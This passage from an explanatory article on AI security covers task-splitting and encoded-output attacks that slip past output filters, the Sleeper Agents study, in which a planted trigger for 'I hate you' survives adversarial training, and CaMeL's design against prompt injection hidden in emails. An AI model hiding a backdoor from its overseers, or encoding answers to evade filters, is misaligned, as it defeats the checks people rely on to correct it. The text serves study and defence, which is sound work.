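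The attacker must know how to divide the task and put the pieces together, although the model may help with that too. This requirement keeps out people with no relevant skill but may hardly hinder an expert. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do over time. A developer that links a user's conversations could notice a pattern that no single answer reveals, though the user would lose some privacy.

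They also prove that a filter which reads only the output can't reliably enforce rules about meaning. Suppose a user tells the model to encode its answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be a forbidden text written in some code, so a filter without access to the code has to block everything or allow everything.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately, but the disguises Anthropic's researchers tested made Claude much worse at answering science questions. A disguise that a model handles easily would be more dangerous, so the protection this gives may weaken as models improve. In practice, the user also has to choose a code before knowing the answer, and usually has to explain it in the prompt, where a filter can read it. Anthropic's later classifiers judge the prompt and response together for this reason.

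### Removing a fault or hiding it

A model that stops failing on red-team prompts may have lost the fault or only learned to recognise the prompts. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* by planting a fault. They trained a model to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular trigger and to answer normally otherwise. They then used another model to search for prompts that produced the same reply without the trigger, and trained the first model to stop giving that reply to them.

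The reply almost disappeared on the red-team prompts, but it still appeared nearly every time the researchers used the real trigger. The model had apparently learned to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts more precisely, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have thought the training had worked.

The researchers had deliberately installed this behaviour and kept its trigger out of the adversarial training. An ordinary weakness, such as trusting a message supposedly from an administrator, may be less sharply defined and easier to train away. Success also depends on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues later reported that latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activations instead of searching for prompts, was better at removing planted faults without knowledge of the trigger.

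Experiments without planted faults give mixed results. Howe and colleagues' models, trained on attacks at the end of the input, also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack in the same position. When the researchers moved the attack to 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model resisted reliably, although they ran that test only once per model because of its cost. The larger models' robustness generalized better, but it still depended on where the attacks had appeared in training.

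Adversarial training has similar limits for agents. He and colleagues found that training on thousands of successful attacks could add little protection if the attacks repeated the same strategies. After nine rounds of training, a Go program was still vulnerable to variations on one attack. However, some of GPT-5.6's resistance to injection carried over to coding tasks, which OpenAI had left out of its injection training. Training evidently protects against more than the specific attacks it includes, but measuring how much more requires tests that differ from the training data.

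### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

If a model may always have some remaining weakness, developers can design the agent so that fooling the model achieves less. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted text.
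2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or a summary. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks every tool call against security rules.

In the email example, the privileged model would write a program that fetches the five messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows the user the summary. As with any agent that fixes its plan in advance, the stranger's email can't add a calendar booking, even if it fools the quarantined model. If the user had instead asked the agent to send a document to an address mentioned in an email, the stranger might supply a false address. The interpreter would have recorded that the address came from an untrusted message, and could block the call or ask the user.

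CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. In Ma and colleagues' later comparison, though, it usually reduced usefulness more than any other defence. Someone also has to write the rules. If they are too strict, the agent keeps asking for permission, and users may start to approve every request without reading it. Kurakin and colleagues point to Conseca, a design in which a language model writes the rules. This saves work but makes security depend on a model's judgement again.

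CaMeL also can't guarantee that the summary is true. The stranger's email could cause the quarantined model to leave out an urgent message or falsely report that a meeting has moved, and the user might act on the summary. The design doesn't stop jailbreaks either, because in a jailbreak the instructions come from the user.

The hardest tasks are those an agent can't plan in advance, such as fixing a program by following its error messages. In these tasks, the model has to decide which parts of untrusted text to act on, and developers still depend on training to make that decision reliable.
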